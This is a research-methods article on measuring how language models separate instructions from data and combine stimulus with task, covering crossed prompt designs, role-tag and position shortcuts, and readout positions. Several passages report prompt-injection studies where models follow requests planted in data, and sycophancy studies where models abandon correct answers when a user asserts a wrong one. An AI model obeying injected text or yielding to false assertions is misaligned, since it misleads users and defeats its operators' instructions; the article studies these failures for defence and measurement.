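Larger models did not separate instructions from data better than smaller ones. Gemma-2B had the highest score with a plain prompt, but it answered only 36.7% of the probes when it was supposed to answer them. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, which would raise their separation scores even if they were no better at recognizing the boundary. GPT-4's jump to 95.3% is impressive, but GPT-4 also helped write the dataset. For the seven open models, fine-tuning (further training of a model's weights) raised average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

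Matching on witness words can also produce errors. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that a witness may occur inside a longer word, or a model may quote a probe without following it. Either error makes a model look worse at separation than it is.

A low score is less damaging for experiments on units than for email assistants. Chat models learn to follow requests in the user turn, so we should expect them to answer a question there. The score also applies only to content that includes a request. "The museum is open today" contains no request, so a model with poor separation can still treat it as a fact to report on. The risk is greatest for stimuli such as emails, forum posts and exam questions, which often ask for something.

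### Shortcuts in role learning

A high separation score would not show how a model tells the two kinds of text apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model to use the system and user roles or only to recognise the kinds of text that usually fill them.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept to the system prompt's task much better after fine-tuning on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be read either as content or as a request. In one example, the system prompt asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's message was "What if humans could live forever?", and the right reply was "Hypothetical".

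Then they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. A model that relied on roles should have replied differently, because the text that had been content was now the instruction. The tested model's replies stayed largely the same. It appeared to carry out whichever text looked like a typical system task, regardless of which message contained it. Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this shortcut.

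The retrained model also used position as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues added general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" to the system prompt. The model became much more likely to follow the user's text instead of the key instruction when these sentences came before that instruction, but they did little harm when they came after it. In a yes-or-no task with a competing request in the user turn, the first such insertions before the key instruction cut performance from 100% to below 50%.

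The extra sentences had meanings of their own, so the researchers also tried moving the key instruction without adding any. In one version they inserted blank tokens before it. In another they changed only the tokens' *position IDs*, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Both changes weakened the key instruction's effect on the reply. The model was giving an instruction more authority the closer it was to the start of the text.

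Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary prompt formats mark roles too weakly. The only reliable signals are the order of the messages and the few special tokens between them. Their remedy adds a gap to the position IDs. If the last system token has position k, the user's tokens get

k + 1 + d, k + 2 + d, k + 3 + d, …

where d is a fixed distance. With k = 8 and d = 512, the first user token has position 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same, and the model learns to use the gap during fine-tuning.

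With the original training data, the gap improved Llama's results on three of four test sets with competing user requests and lowered its result on the fourth from 90% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs to a password-checking task was 96–97%, close to the 98% from normal fine-tuning.

The remedy deliberately ties position to role, so a unit that responds to the jump in position looks exactly like one that responds to the role. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to vary the size of the jump while keeping the role tags fixed.

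### Marking the role of every token

A conventional model has no information about role at its very first step. The list of numbers it starts from for each token, called an *embedding*, is the same for "translate" in an instruction as in a novel. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, apply a standard result to this problem. If a representation is equally likely to come from trusted instructions or untrusted content, the lowest possible error rate in guessing its source is

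½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the error rate is 50%. If they don't overlap, TV is 1 and the error rate is 0. A TV of 0.8 gives an error rate of 10%. But the distributions may also differ because instructions and documents are about different topics, so a low error rate doesn't prove that the model represents role.

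Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the embeddings themselves. The software that assembles the prompt labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and changes one sign:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation turns an embedding of (3, 1, 2, 5) into (−1, 3, −5, 2). The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 + 2 × (−5) + 5 × 2 = 0. The rotation adds no trainable parameters. It gives a language model something like the separate task input lines in the recurrent networks that neuroscientists build, although it labels only each token's role, not which task to perform.

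The researchers fine-tuned six models on the same ordinary instruction data, with and without the rotation. The conventional versions had special tokens around each block and a prompt that explained which part was which. Rotation raised the separation score in every model. The smallest gain was 12.3 percentage points, for Llama 2 7B, and the largest was 44.1, for Mistral 7B. The conventional version of Qwen3 8B, a newer model than those in the 2024 study, scored only 45.3%, and rotation raised this to 71.4%.

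To see where role information appears inside the network, Zverev and colleagues trained a *linear probe* at each layer, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a token's activations to predict whether the token belongs to the instruction or the data. A probe could succeed just by spotting instruction-like words, so they replaced the data with a randomly chosen instruction in half of the examples. They used 517 prompts, balanced the two classes, and tested the probe on 30% of the dataset.

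With the rotation, the probe was 100% accurate from the start, as expected, since the embeddings already carry the label. Its accuracy also stayed higher than in the other models through the later layers. In the conventional models, a probe could reliably separate the two kinds of input only after several layers. A rival method that adds a learned vector to data embeddings also started at 100%, but fell to roughly the conventional level in later layers.

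The probe's success in conventional models doesn't show that they represent role itself. The prompt template puts the instruction before the data, so a probe could succeed by using position. Replacing some of the data with instructions controls for differences in wording but not in order.

Another measurement shows how easy it is to mistake a text's style for its role. The researchers looked for a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations with high values for instructions and low values for other text, then applied it to 1,000 SEP items with the probe request placed in the data. In the conventional model, this direction was active on 12% of the data tokens and 39% of the tokens in the probe request. With the rotation, the figures were 5% and 15%. A researcher who saw only normal prompts might have concluded that the direction tracked the model's actual instructions.

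The embeddings also affect what the model does. The ASIDE model carried out the probe request almost twice as often when the researchers encoded the same words with instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings.

### Identical text under different roles

A more direct way to isolate role is to change only the text's label. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with incorrect statements such as "5 × 16 = 96". Each statement began as part of the model's own earlier reasoning. The researchers then presented an exact copy as a user message, a tool output, or a system message marked "memory", and asked the model to check its reasoning. They counted how often it explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

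They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each, and at least one change of role produced a significant improvement in 10 of them. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the mistakes in its own arithmetic under the basic instruction, but flagged 86.7% of them when a copy appeared as memory. The experiments on Qwen2.5-72B include several useful controls:

| Where the copy of the wrong statement appears | Explicitly corrected |
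|---|---|
| no copy added | 16.7% |
| again within the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| in a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| in plain brackets, with no role | 33.3% |
| in a neutral XML tag, with no role | 40.0% |
| in a user message | 43.3% |
| in a tool's output | 43.3% |
| in a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Repeating the statement within the model's reasoning made little difference, so repetition doesn't explain the gain. The system role alone doesn't explain it either, because a system message with a nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets. Much of the effect depends on the word "memory", and an experimenter who recorded only the role, "system" or "user", would miss this.

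The models could often do the arithmetic anyway. Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct final answer 76.7% of the time with no copy added, and none of the changes of role affected that rate significantly. The label mainly affected whether the model pointed out the mistake.

Ordinary words can have a similar effect without role tags. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions, added a sentence to each that gave a wrong answer, and varied only the label in front of that sentence. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong answer 95.6% of the time after "Instruction:", 80.2% after "Reference:", 72.4% with no label, and 11.4% after "Example:".

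These labels don't always work through their meaning. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the made-up label "Zorple:" led to the wrong answer 88.4% of the time, slightly more than "Instruction:" at 85.4%. The effect also depended on the content, since models almost never adopted the wrong answer on problems that required arithmetic. In a study of conjunctive encoding, a label can therefore interact with the stimulus even when the experimenter thinks of it as formatting.

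*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representations of a text's role follow its style more than its tag.

### Does the model need to represent the variable?

An experimenter could reply that none of this makes the task context a bad variable. A botanist can test whether plants grow better when watered on Mondays than on Fridays, although plants have no representation of weekdays. Similarly, an experimenter can set C, measure Y, and report whether the activation changes. The two-argument definition from Zverev and colleagues also makes no assumption about how a model handles the arguments.

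The reply is right about what makes an experimental factor valid. A factor can have a large effect even when researchers fail to find a representation that explains it. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-72B's final-layer embeddings to predict whether the model would correct a statement. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. Yet presenting the statement as memory instead of as reasoning raised the correction rate by 46.7 percentage points. The label's effect was clear without the probe, which could easily have missed information that other methods would find.

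But the reply doesn't justify saying that a unit encodes the task. If the botanist's plants get more water on Mondays, the experiment still measures the effect of the Monday routine, but we learn nothing from it about the effect of the day itself. Likewise, if every museum question comes first, the experiment correctly measures how a unit responds to task and position together. The three tests of a definition show that an experimenter can vary the task separately, but not that a particular prompt set does so.

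The evidence needed depends on the claim. A measurement is enough to show that a unit's activation differs between two sets of prompts. Showing that the unit responds to the task also requires evidence that position, style, topic and tags don't explain the difference. Showing that the model uses a task variable requires still more evidence, because a unit can respond to the task without affecting the reply.

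### The swap check

A simple check is to swap two texts that can each serve as either task or content. Let A be "Translate the text into French" and B be "Count the words in the text". With A as the system message and B as the user message, a model that follows the roles should translate B as "Comptez les mots du texte". After the swap, it should count the words in A and reply "5". If it translates both times, it isn't using the roles to choose the task.

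This swap changes the order of the texts as well as their roles. Four arrangements separate the two. The table shows how three idealised units would respond, with each activation taken on the words of text A:

| Arrangement | Unit that responds to the system tag | Unit that responds to the first message | Unit that responds to the wording of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| system: A, then user: B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
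| user: A, then system: B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| user: B, then system: A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| system: B, then user: A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison. Text A has the same words in both, and a unit's activation on A can't depend on B, which comes later. If the tokens of A are also at matching positions, any difference in activation must come from the tag.

Some chat formats accept a system message only at the start, so an experimenter can instead put the same text in a user message and in a tool's output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses a similar design to train probes for role, placing the same web documents in different roles. It records activations only on the document's own tokens, and uses 630 documents for training and 70 others for validation. Ordinary web pages are also useful because most of their sentences don't sound like instructions.

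Three precautions make the comparison more reliable:

- Compare the token sequences as well as the characters, because a tokenizer can join the start of a text to whatever comes before it.
- Include a nonsense tag, to find out whether the unit responds to a particular role or to any unfamiliar boundary.
- Repeat the check with many pairs of texts, and compare the effect of the tag with the normal variation between texts.

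If a unit responds to the tag or to position, the experimenter should keep that feature the same for every task or vary it independently of the task. A unit that keeps the same activation in all four rows may respond to requests for translation, or just to the word "French". Changing A to "Summarise the text in French" and then to "Traduisez le texte" would help distinguish these two possibilities.

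## Building a crossed set of prompts

We can only detect a unit's response to a combination of stimulus and task if the same stimulus appears under more than one task. In a *crossed design*, every stimulus appears under every task context, and each combination is one *cell*. The museum and café example is small enough to build in full.

The first step is to choose the levels of each variable, here four for the stimulus and two for the task. The second step is to write a prompt for every cell, including the ones that look uninformative. One prompt might read "The museum is open today. The café is closed today. A means open and B means closed. Which letter applies to the museum?" The third sentence is an answer key, and a second version of the prompt reverses it so that A means closed and B means open.

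| Museum | Café | Question is about | Correct answer | Output if A means open | Output if A means closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | museum | closed | B | A |
| closed | closed | café | closed | B | A |
| closed | open | museum | closed | B | A |
| closed | open | café | open | A | B |
| open | closed | museum | open | A | B |
| open | closed | café | closed | B | A |
| open | open | museum | open | A | B |
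| open | open | café | open | A | B |

Nuisance factors are also worth varying, because models react to details that look trivial. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added five quotation marks to the start and end of each prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 43.48% to 21.87%.

For the museum and café, an experimenter might use two orders for the facts, two answer keys, four wordings and six pairs of places, such as a library and a bakery. Crossing these with the eight cells gives 8 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 768 prompts. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) uses a similar set built from three facts, with 64 prompts for each group of names.

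Full crossing also balances the nuisance factors, because each wording appears equally often in every cell. Balancing wording against stimulus and task separately can leave it confounded with the answer. Suppose an experimenter uses only the two stimuli in which one place is open and the other closed, and gives wording 1 to the two cells where the correct answer is "open" and wording 2 to the other two. Each wording occurs once with each stimulus and once with each task, but a unit that responds only to wording 1 has the same activations as a unit that encodes the answer.

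Crossing every factor sometimes requires more prompts than a study can run. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave models a political questionnaire and varied eight features of the prompt, which allowed 134,400 combinations. They drew batches of 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the levels of each factor, so each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times per batch. They warn that this does not make every interaction identifiable. A study of conjunctive encoding tests for an interaction, so it should cross stimulus, task and answer key in full and sample only the remaining factors, separately within each combination of those three.

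The experimenter then has to check that the model can do every task. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave seven models factual statements with instructions to judge them honestly, neutrally or incorrectly. Under the neutral instruction, Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged 97% of simple affirmative statements but only 53% of statements joined by "or", which is close to guessing. Mistral-7B still gave the true answer for 92% of simple statements when told to be deceptive. In cells like these, the task label doesn't describe what the model is doing. If the model fails on a few stimuli, it is better to remove those stimuli from every task than to delete only the failed prompts, which would leave some combinations of stimulus and task missing.

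The last step is to set some prompts aside for testing. A model has so many units that a few will match any pattern in one batch of prompts by chance. With three wordings and four pairs of places, the experimenter can search for units on 384 prompts and test the best candidates on the 64 prompts where both the wording and the places are new. Related prompts need to stay on the same side of this split. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept all versions of a question together, so that no question appeared in both training and testing. Long and colleagues held out whole topics, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising words.

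### Crossed and nested designs

The alternative to crossing is *nesting*, in which each level of one factor has its own levels of another. Prompt sets are often nested because nesting is convenient. For example, an experimenter might use sentences from novels for a translation task and arithmetic problems for an addition task.

For two stimuli and two tasks, the interaction is

[Y(s₁,c₁) − Y(s₂,c₁)] − [Y(s₁,c₂) − Y(s₂,c₂)]

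The interaction between stimulus and task is zero for any unit that adds a stimulus effect to a task effect. Measuring it requires the difference between s₁ and s₂ under both tasks, so it can't be computed if they appear only under c₁. Using two other stimuli for the second task doesn't help. Suppose a unit has activations of 6 and 2 on two sentences to translate, and 3 and 3 on two sums. The difference between stimuli is 4 under one task and 0 under the other. This could mean that the task changes how the unit responds to content, but a unit that ignored the task and responded only to the four texts could produce the same activations. More items of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because each new item would also belong to only one task.

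Wordings can be nested too, if each item has its own paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues analyse their data this way. Y is 1 if a model answers an item correctly under a given version of the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. With D for the item and P for the change to the prompt, they split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y|D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y|D)]

The first part measures how much average accuracy differs between items. The second measures how much the result changes between versions of the same item. Here are two imaginary models answering four questions:

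| | Model 1, version 1 | Model 1, version 2 | Model 2, version 1 | Model 2, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models have a total variance of 0.25, with 0.125 between questions and 0.125 within them. But model 2 does better with version 1 overall, while for model 1 the better version depends on the question. A crossed design reveals this difference if version 1 is the same rewording for every question. If each question has its own paraphrases, the version numbers are arbitrary and the two models look the same.

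The nested split does set an upper limit on the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the second, within-item part also includes any randomness in a model's replies. They therefore treat it as an upper bound on the variance due to changes in the prompt alone. It made up roughly half of the total variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Activations have no such randomness, so a unit's within-item variance directly measures how much wording matters. Neither a general effect of wording nor an effect specific to certain items can exceed this variance, but it can't be used to determine whether stimulus and task interact.

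### The correct answer as a hidden third variable

Even a perfectly crossed set contains a third variable, the correct answer a(s, c), which is a function of the stimulus and the task. That is why the unit that carried the answer in the museum example had half a bit of synergy.

The effect is stronger with the honest and deceptive instructions that Long and colleagues used, because they require opposite replies to every statement. Suppose half the statements are true, and true and false statements alike are paired with deceptive instructions half the time. A unit that is active when the required output is "True" will be active for true statements under honest instructions and for false ones under deceptive instructions. This is the exclusive-or pattern, with its full bit of synergy, and here it specifies which word the model should produce.

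Long and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the three instructions and found that the probes could predict the required output under all three. But a probe trained only on deceptive prompts can succeed by reading whether the statement is true and returning the opposite label, so this result doesn't show that the model had combined the statement and the instruction at the point they probed.

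Reversed answer keys help with part of the problem by separating the answer from the letter that stands for it. If the museum is open and the question is about the museum, the correct answer is "open" under both keys, but the output changes from A to B. Reversing the key therefore changes the activation of a unit that carries the letter, but not of one that carries the truth value. If both keys are equally common in every cell, a unit that is 1 for A and 0 for B averages ½ in all eight cells, so it no longer appears to depend on the stimulus or the task.

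The two can vary separately inside models. Jang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict, from a model's final-layer activations, whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. The classifier scored 0.815 under ordinary yes-or-no instructions, but only 0.640 when "No" meant correct. After they removed the part of the classifier that lay along a few directions associated with changes of instruction, its score rose to 0.781, so the activations still contained information about correctness. Halfway through the network, the original classifier did almost equally well under both instructions.

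Swapping the letters A and B hardly affected the classifier, so letters make a cleaner answer key than words with their own meanings. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a similar sequence in multiple-choice questions. When researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, the results indicated that the model first chose an option by its content and only later matched it to a letter.

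Reversing the key can't separate a truth-value unit from a unit that combines particular content with a particular task. For example, a unit might be active when the museum is open and the question is about the museum, but not respond to the café at all. Reversing the key leaves the facts, the question and the truth value unchanged, so neither this unit nor the one that carries "open" will respond.

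Comparing the two questions for each stimulus does separate them. Let d be the unit's activation for the museum question minus its activation for the café question, with the facts unchanged:

| The unit's activation is 1 when | d, both closed | d, only café open | d, only museum open | d, both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the correct answer is "open" | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| the question is about the museum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
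| the museum is open and the question is about it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only the museum is open and the question is about it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a unit simply adds a stimulus effect, a task effect t and an effect a for the answer "open". The stimulus effect cancels, and the four values of d are t, t − a, t + a and t. Any such unit must therefore satisfy two equations:

d(both open) = d(both closed)

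d(only museum open) + d(only café open) = d(both open) + d(both closed)

The first two units in the table satisfy both equations. The third doesn't satisfy the first equation and the fourth doesn't satisfy the second, so each of these two combines stimulus and task in a way that the answer can't explain.

This test needs stimuli with the same answer under both tasks. Although only *opposite-answer items*, whose correct answer changes with the task, show which question the model answered, a set with only those two stimuli gives just t − a and t + a. Some choice of t and a will fit any two numbers, so the answer could account for every interaction in the data.

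Psychologists have used a similar comparison. *Cognitive Control*, a review of how people regulate their actions, describes a rule-switching experiment in which the rule could change while the stimulus and required response stayed the same. This let researchers measure the effect of changing the rule separately from that of changing the stimulus or response.

A unit that carries the answer is conjunctive by definition, but earlier components may have combined the stimulus and task context and passed only the result to this unit.

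### Three wordings in one factorial study

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, used a crossed design to study how easily a model gives up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. They put 100 four-option questions to seven open-weight models in each of six African languages, for a total of 4,200 combinations. They kept the 1,415 cases in which the model's first answer was correct.

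An English follow-up then named a wrong option. One factor was whether it suggested the option ("Candidate answer:") or asserted it ("Correct answer:"). The other was whether it included a request to verify the question independently. Awuni and colleagues wrote three families of wording for this 2 × 2 design and fixed them in advance. They ran every case through all four cells in all three families and collected 16,980 responses.

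The models chose the wrong option 54.1% of the time after a suggestion and 74.7% after an assertion. With the request to verify, the rates were 26.8% and 67.0%. The effect of asserting is the average of two differences:

½ × [(74.7 − 54.1) + (67.0 − 26.8)] = 30.4 percentage points

Verification lowered the rate by 17.4 points on average, but it also widened the gap between suggestion and assertion from 20.5 points to 40.2, an interaction of 19.7 points. If the researchers had studied assertion only in prompts that asked for verification, they would have found about twice the effect they would have found in prompts that didn't.

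They calculated these contrasts within each case, averaged them over the three wordings, and then averaged over cases. Each comparison therefore involves the same model, language and question, so differences in difficulty cancel out. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. The 1,415 cases come from only 100 questions, so they aren't independent. To get a confidence interval, Awuni and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, keeping all the cases from each question together. The interval for the effect of asserting was 28.4 to 32.3 points.

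Some questions could have passed the filter through lucky guesses, since a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. So the researchers asked each question again with the options in a different order. In the 611 cases where the model was still correct, the effect of asserting was 34.8 points, so guessing doesn't explain the effect.

| Wording family | How it asserts the wrong option X | Effect of asserting | Effect of verifying | Interaction |
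|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Correct answer: X" | 42.5 | −13.8 | 19.9 |
| Sentence | "The correct answer is X" | 28.5 | −11.5 | 16.5 |
| Consider | "Treat X as the correct answer" | 20.1 | −27.0 | 22.7 |

The narrow interval applies to new questions of the same kind asked with these three wordings. It doesn't cover a fourth wording, and two of the three families already lie outside it. When Awuni and colleagues resampled the wording families as well as the questions, the interval widened to 20.7 to 42.0 points. Even the wider interval mostly reflects the range of the three families. The probability that a resample of three consists entirely of one particular family is 1/27, or 3.7%, so the ends of a 95% interval fall close to the smallest and largest values.

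The data suggest that asserting the option in an unseen wording will probably raise the rate, but it is hard to predict by how much. The choice of words can change the result completely. In a separate test with follow-ups in Twi, one paraphrase lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%.

### Treating wording as a random factor

A factor is *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the levels tested, and *random* if those levels stand in for a larger population. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts how the psycholinguist Clark (1973) described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a few words or sentences and then draw conclusions about language in general. Brain-imaging researchers have made the same mistake. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that standardized effects often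 shrank by half or more once the analysis treated stimuli as random.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this idea to prompts. The model and temperature are fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose, while items and wordings are random. For one model at one temperature, with N items crossed with V wordings, the main terms in the variance of an average result are

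σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(N × V)

Suppose the item variance is 1, the wording variance is 0.04 and the third term is negligible. With 100 items and one wording, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Raising the number of items to 10,000 only lowers it to about 0.04, because adding items doesn't reduce the error that comes from wording. Keeping 100 items and using four wordings lowers it to 0.02.

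A study of conjunctive encoding depends on how much the interaction varies between wordings. A simple approach is to calculate the interaction separately for each wording and treat the results as the data. If the three AfriSyCo families were a random sample of wordings, a standard 95% interval for the average interaction would run from about 12 to 27 points. The same calculation for the effect of asserting gives about 2 to 59 points. Here the interaction generalizes to new wordings better than the main effect, but three wordings are very few for estimating either.

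Assuming that the effect is the same for every wording is risky. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, a study of nested data in neuroscience, found that even small unmodelled variation in an effect between clusters of data raises the false positive rate.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, Messing found that all the terms involving wording together made up only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. This is compatible with Brittlebench's much larger figure, which is for variation in single answers and includes the effects of typos and padding. Changes that help on some questions and hurt on others largely cancel in an average, but they would not cancel in an analysis of how one unit responds to particular stimuli.

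Wordings can count as samples from one population only if they all express the same task. Messing requires them to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, so asking a model to reason before it answers is a separate factor in the design. Romanou and colleagues require only that the correct answer stay the same and that the question keep the information needed to answer it. An AI judge found five failures in 2,400 altered questions, for example where a change had damaged a phrase like "greater than".

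Two questions can have the same correct answer on one item and still be different tasks. For example, "Is the museum open or closed?" and "Is the café open or closed?" have the same correct answer when both places are open. In a study that varies the task, a new wording of the museum question therefore has to keep the same correct answer as the original for all four stimuli. It also needs a café version that differs only in the name of the place. Otherwise the wording varies along with the task, and an apparent difference between tasks may come only from the wording.

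## Choosing where in the sequence to read the unit

A unit has a value at every token of a prompt, so the experimenter has to choose a *readout position*, the token at which to record the unit's value. A poor choice can determine the result before any measurement is made.

A unit's value can't depend on later tokens because attention in most language models is *causal*. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this constraint as

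h_t = f(x₁, …, x_t)

where x₁ to x_t are the first t tokens and h_t is the list of activations at token t.

Take two stimuli, "Soup was cold." and "Soup was great.", and two tasks, "Translate:" and "Rate:". If every word and punctuation mark is one token, each prompt has six tokens. The table lists what a unit's activation can depend on at each of them:

| Token | Content first | Can depend on | Instruction first | Can depend on |
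|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup | neither | Translate / Rate | task |
| 2 | was | neither | : | task |
| 3 | cold / great | stimulus | Soup | task |
| 4 | . | stimulus | was | task |
| 5 | Translate / Rate | both | cold / great | both |
| 6 | : | both | . | both |

When the content comes first, a unit has the same activation on "cold" whichever task follows. I(Y;S,C) therefore equals I(Y;S), and the PID identities give Unq_C + Syn = 0. If no PID term can be negative, the synergy at this token is zero for every unit in the model, so an experimenter who finds no conjunctive units at content tokens in this order has learned nothing about the model. The zero is still useful for checking the software, because a clear difference between tasks at these tokens means that the code has recorded the wrong token or that the prompts already differ before it.

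Putting the instruction first removes only part of the restriction. "Soup" comes before the word that distinguishes the two stimuli, so a unit read at "Soup" can carry the task but not the stimulus. If a prompt asks about the café but gives the museum's status first, no unit can carry the correct answer until the prompt gives the café's status.

### What the order changes

Ok and Lee tested 21 models on reading comprehension. Accuracy averaged 69.26% when the passage came before the question and the answer options, and 54.54% when it came after them. In the second order, the final token can still attend to the whole input, but the activations on the options contain no information about the passage. Models that let tokens attend in both directions had almost no gap in accuracy between the two orders. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

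Repeating the content would also help an experimenter who wants to put it before the instruction, because units read at a second copy after the instruction can reflect both the stimulus and the task. But units may respond to the repetition itself, so every task needs the same second copy.

Content tokens that follow an instruction can combine the two variables, and models appear to use this. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists of items and requests such as "find the fruit". When the request came after the list, a small set of attention heads matched the items to it at the end of the prompt. Disabling 79 of these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on prompts the model had answered correctly. Disabling 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%.

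When the request came first, the model relied mainly on a different method, in which each item's activations already recorded whether the item matched the request. The researchers replaced the items' activations to move this mark to a wrong item, and also replaced the activations at the last two tokens with those from a different request. When they replaced the last two tokens' activations in an early or middle layer, the model chose the marked item, which matched neither request.

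If a unit is active for fruit only when the request is for fruit, that activity could appear on the item tokens when the request comes before the list, but only after the list when the request follows it. Pooling the two orders would mix these cases, so the design should record order as a factor.

Earlier research on order was mostly about performance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, suspected that models forget an instruction that precedes a long input, so they fine-tuned models with the instruction after the input. This raised scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by up to 9.7 points on translation directions missing from the training data. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), placing the query both before and after the data made looking up values in a long list nearly perfect but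 barely helped with questions about several documents.

In later studies, the size of the effect has depended on the material. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found differences below 2 percentage points on reasoning benchmarks. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark with long documents, models filled gaps in the text better when the instruction was closer to the gap. Even where the order hardly changes accuracy, it determines which tokens can carry information about the task.

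### The usual readout positions

| Readout position | What it can reveal | What can contaminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Content tokens, after the instruction | whether the task changes how the model processes the content | the length of the instruction |
| Instruction tokens, after the content | whether the model combines the content with the request as it processes the request | the words of the instruction, which differ between tasks |
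| Last token before the answer | the combined effect of the whole prompt | the answer, and the word or letter that expresses it |
| Average over generated tokens | information that becomes available while the model writes | the model's own words, which also differ between tasks |

For content tokens, a fixed index such as "token 12" fails when a name or an instruction changes length. A safer method, used in *From Associations to Activations* (2026), is to find the last occurrence of a word by matching its characters, select every token that overlaps it, and average the activations on those tokens.

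Reading a unit on "Translate" in one prompt and on "Rate" in the other compares its activity on two different words. The colon that follows is a better place to read it because it is the same token in both prompts. There is evidence that instruction tokens gather information from the content. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) studied models that receive more than one kind of input and an instruction about which one to follow. Blocking attention between the inputs and the words that name the one to follow made the models much worse at following the instruction. Blocking it for the words about output format had little effect, even after the researchers swapped the two parts of the instruction or inserted a longer system prompt.

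Many studies read the last token of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons for this choice: the activations there summarise the whole prompt, they directly precede the first token of the answer, and no generated text has affected them yet. But a unit is also most likely to carry the answer or its letter at this position, because it is so close to the answer. This makes reversed answer keys, and stimuli that have the same answer under both tasks, especially important here.

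Two late positions can also give different results. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the end of a user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the chat template mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the unit can be read before or after that reasoning. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reads both the last input token and the later step at which the model predicts its answer label. Only the reading at the last input token shows what was available before the reasoning began.

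Averaging over the tokens of the prompt usually weakens the signal. Suppose a unit's activation differs between tasks by 3 at each of the last two tokens in the six-token prompt with content first. It can't differ at the first four, so the average differs by only 1.

Averaging activations over generated tokens can work better than using the prompt tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They measured how closely similarities between the model's activations matched similarities between the images. The score was 0.410 for an average over 128 generated tokens and 0.184 for the prompt tokens.

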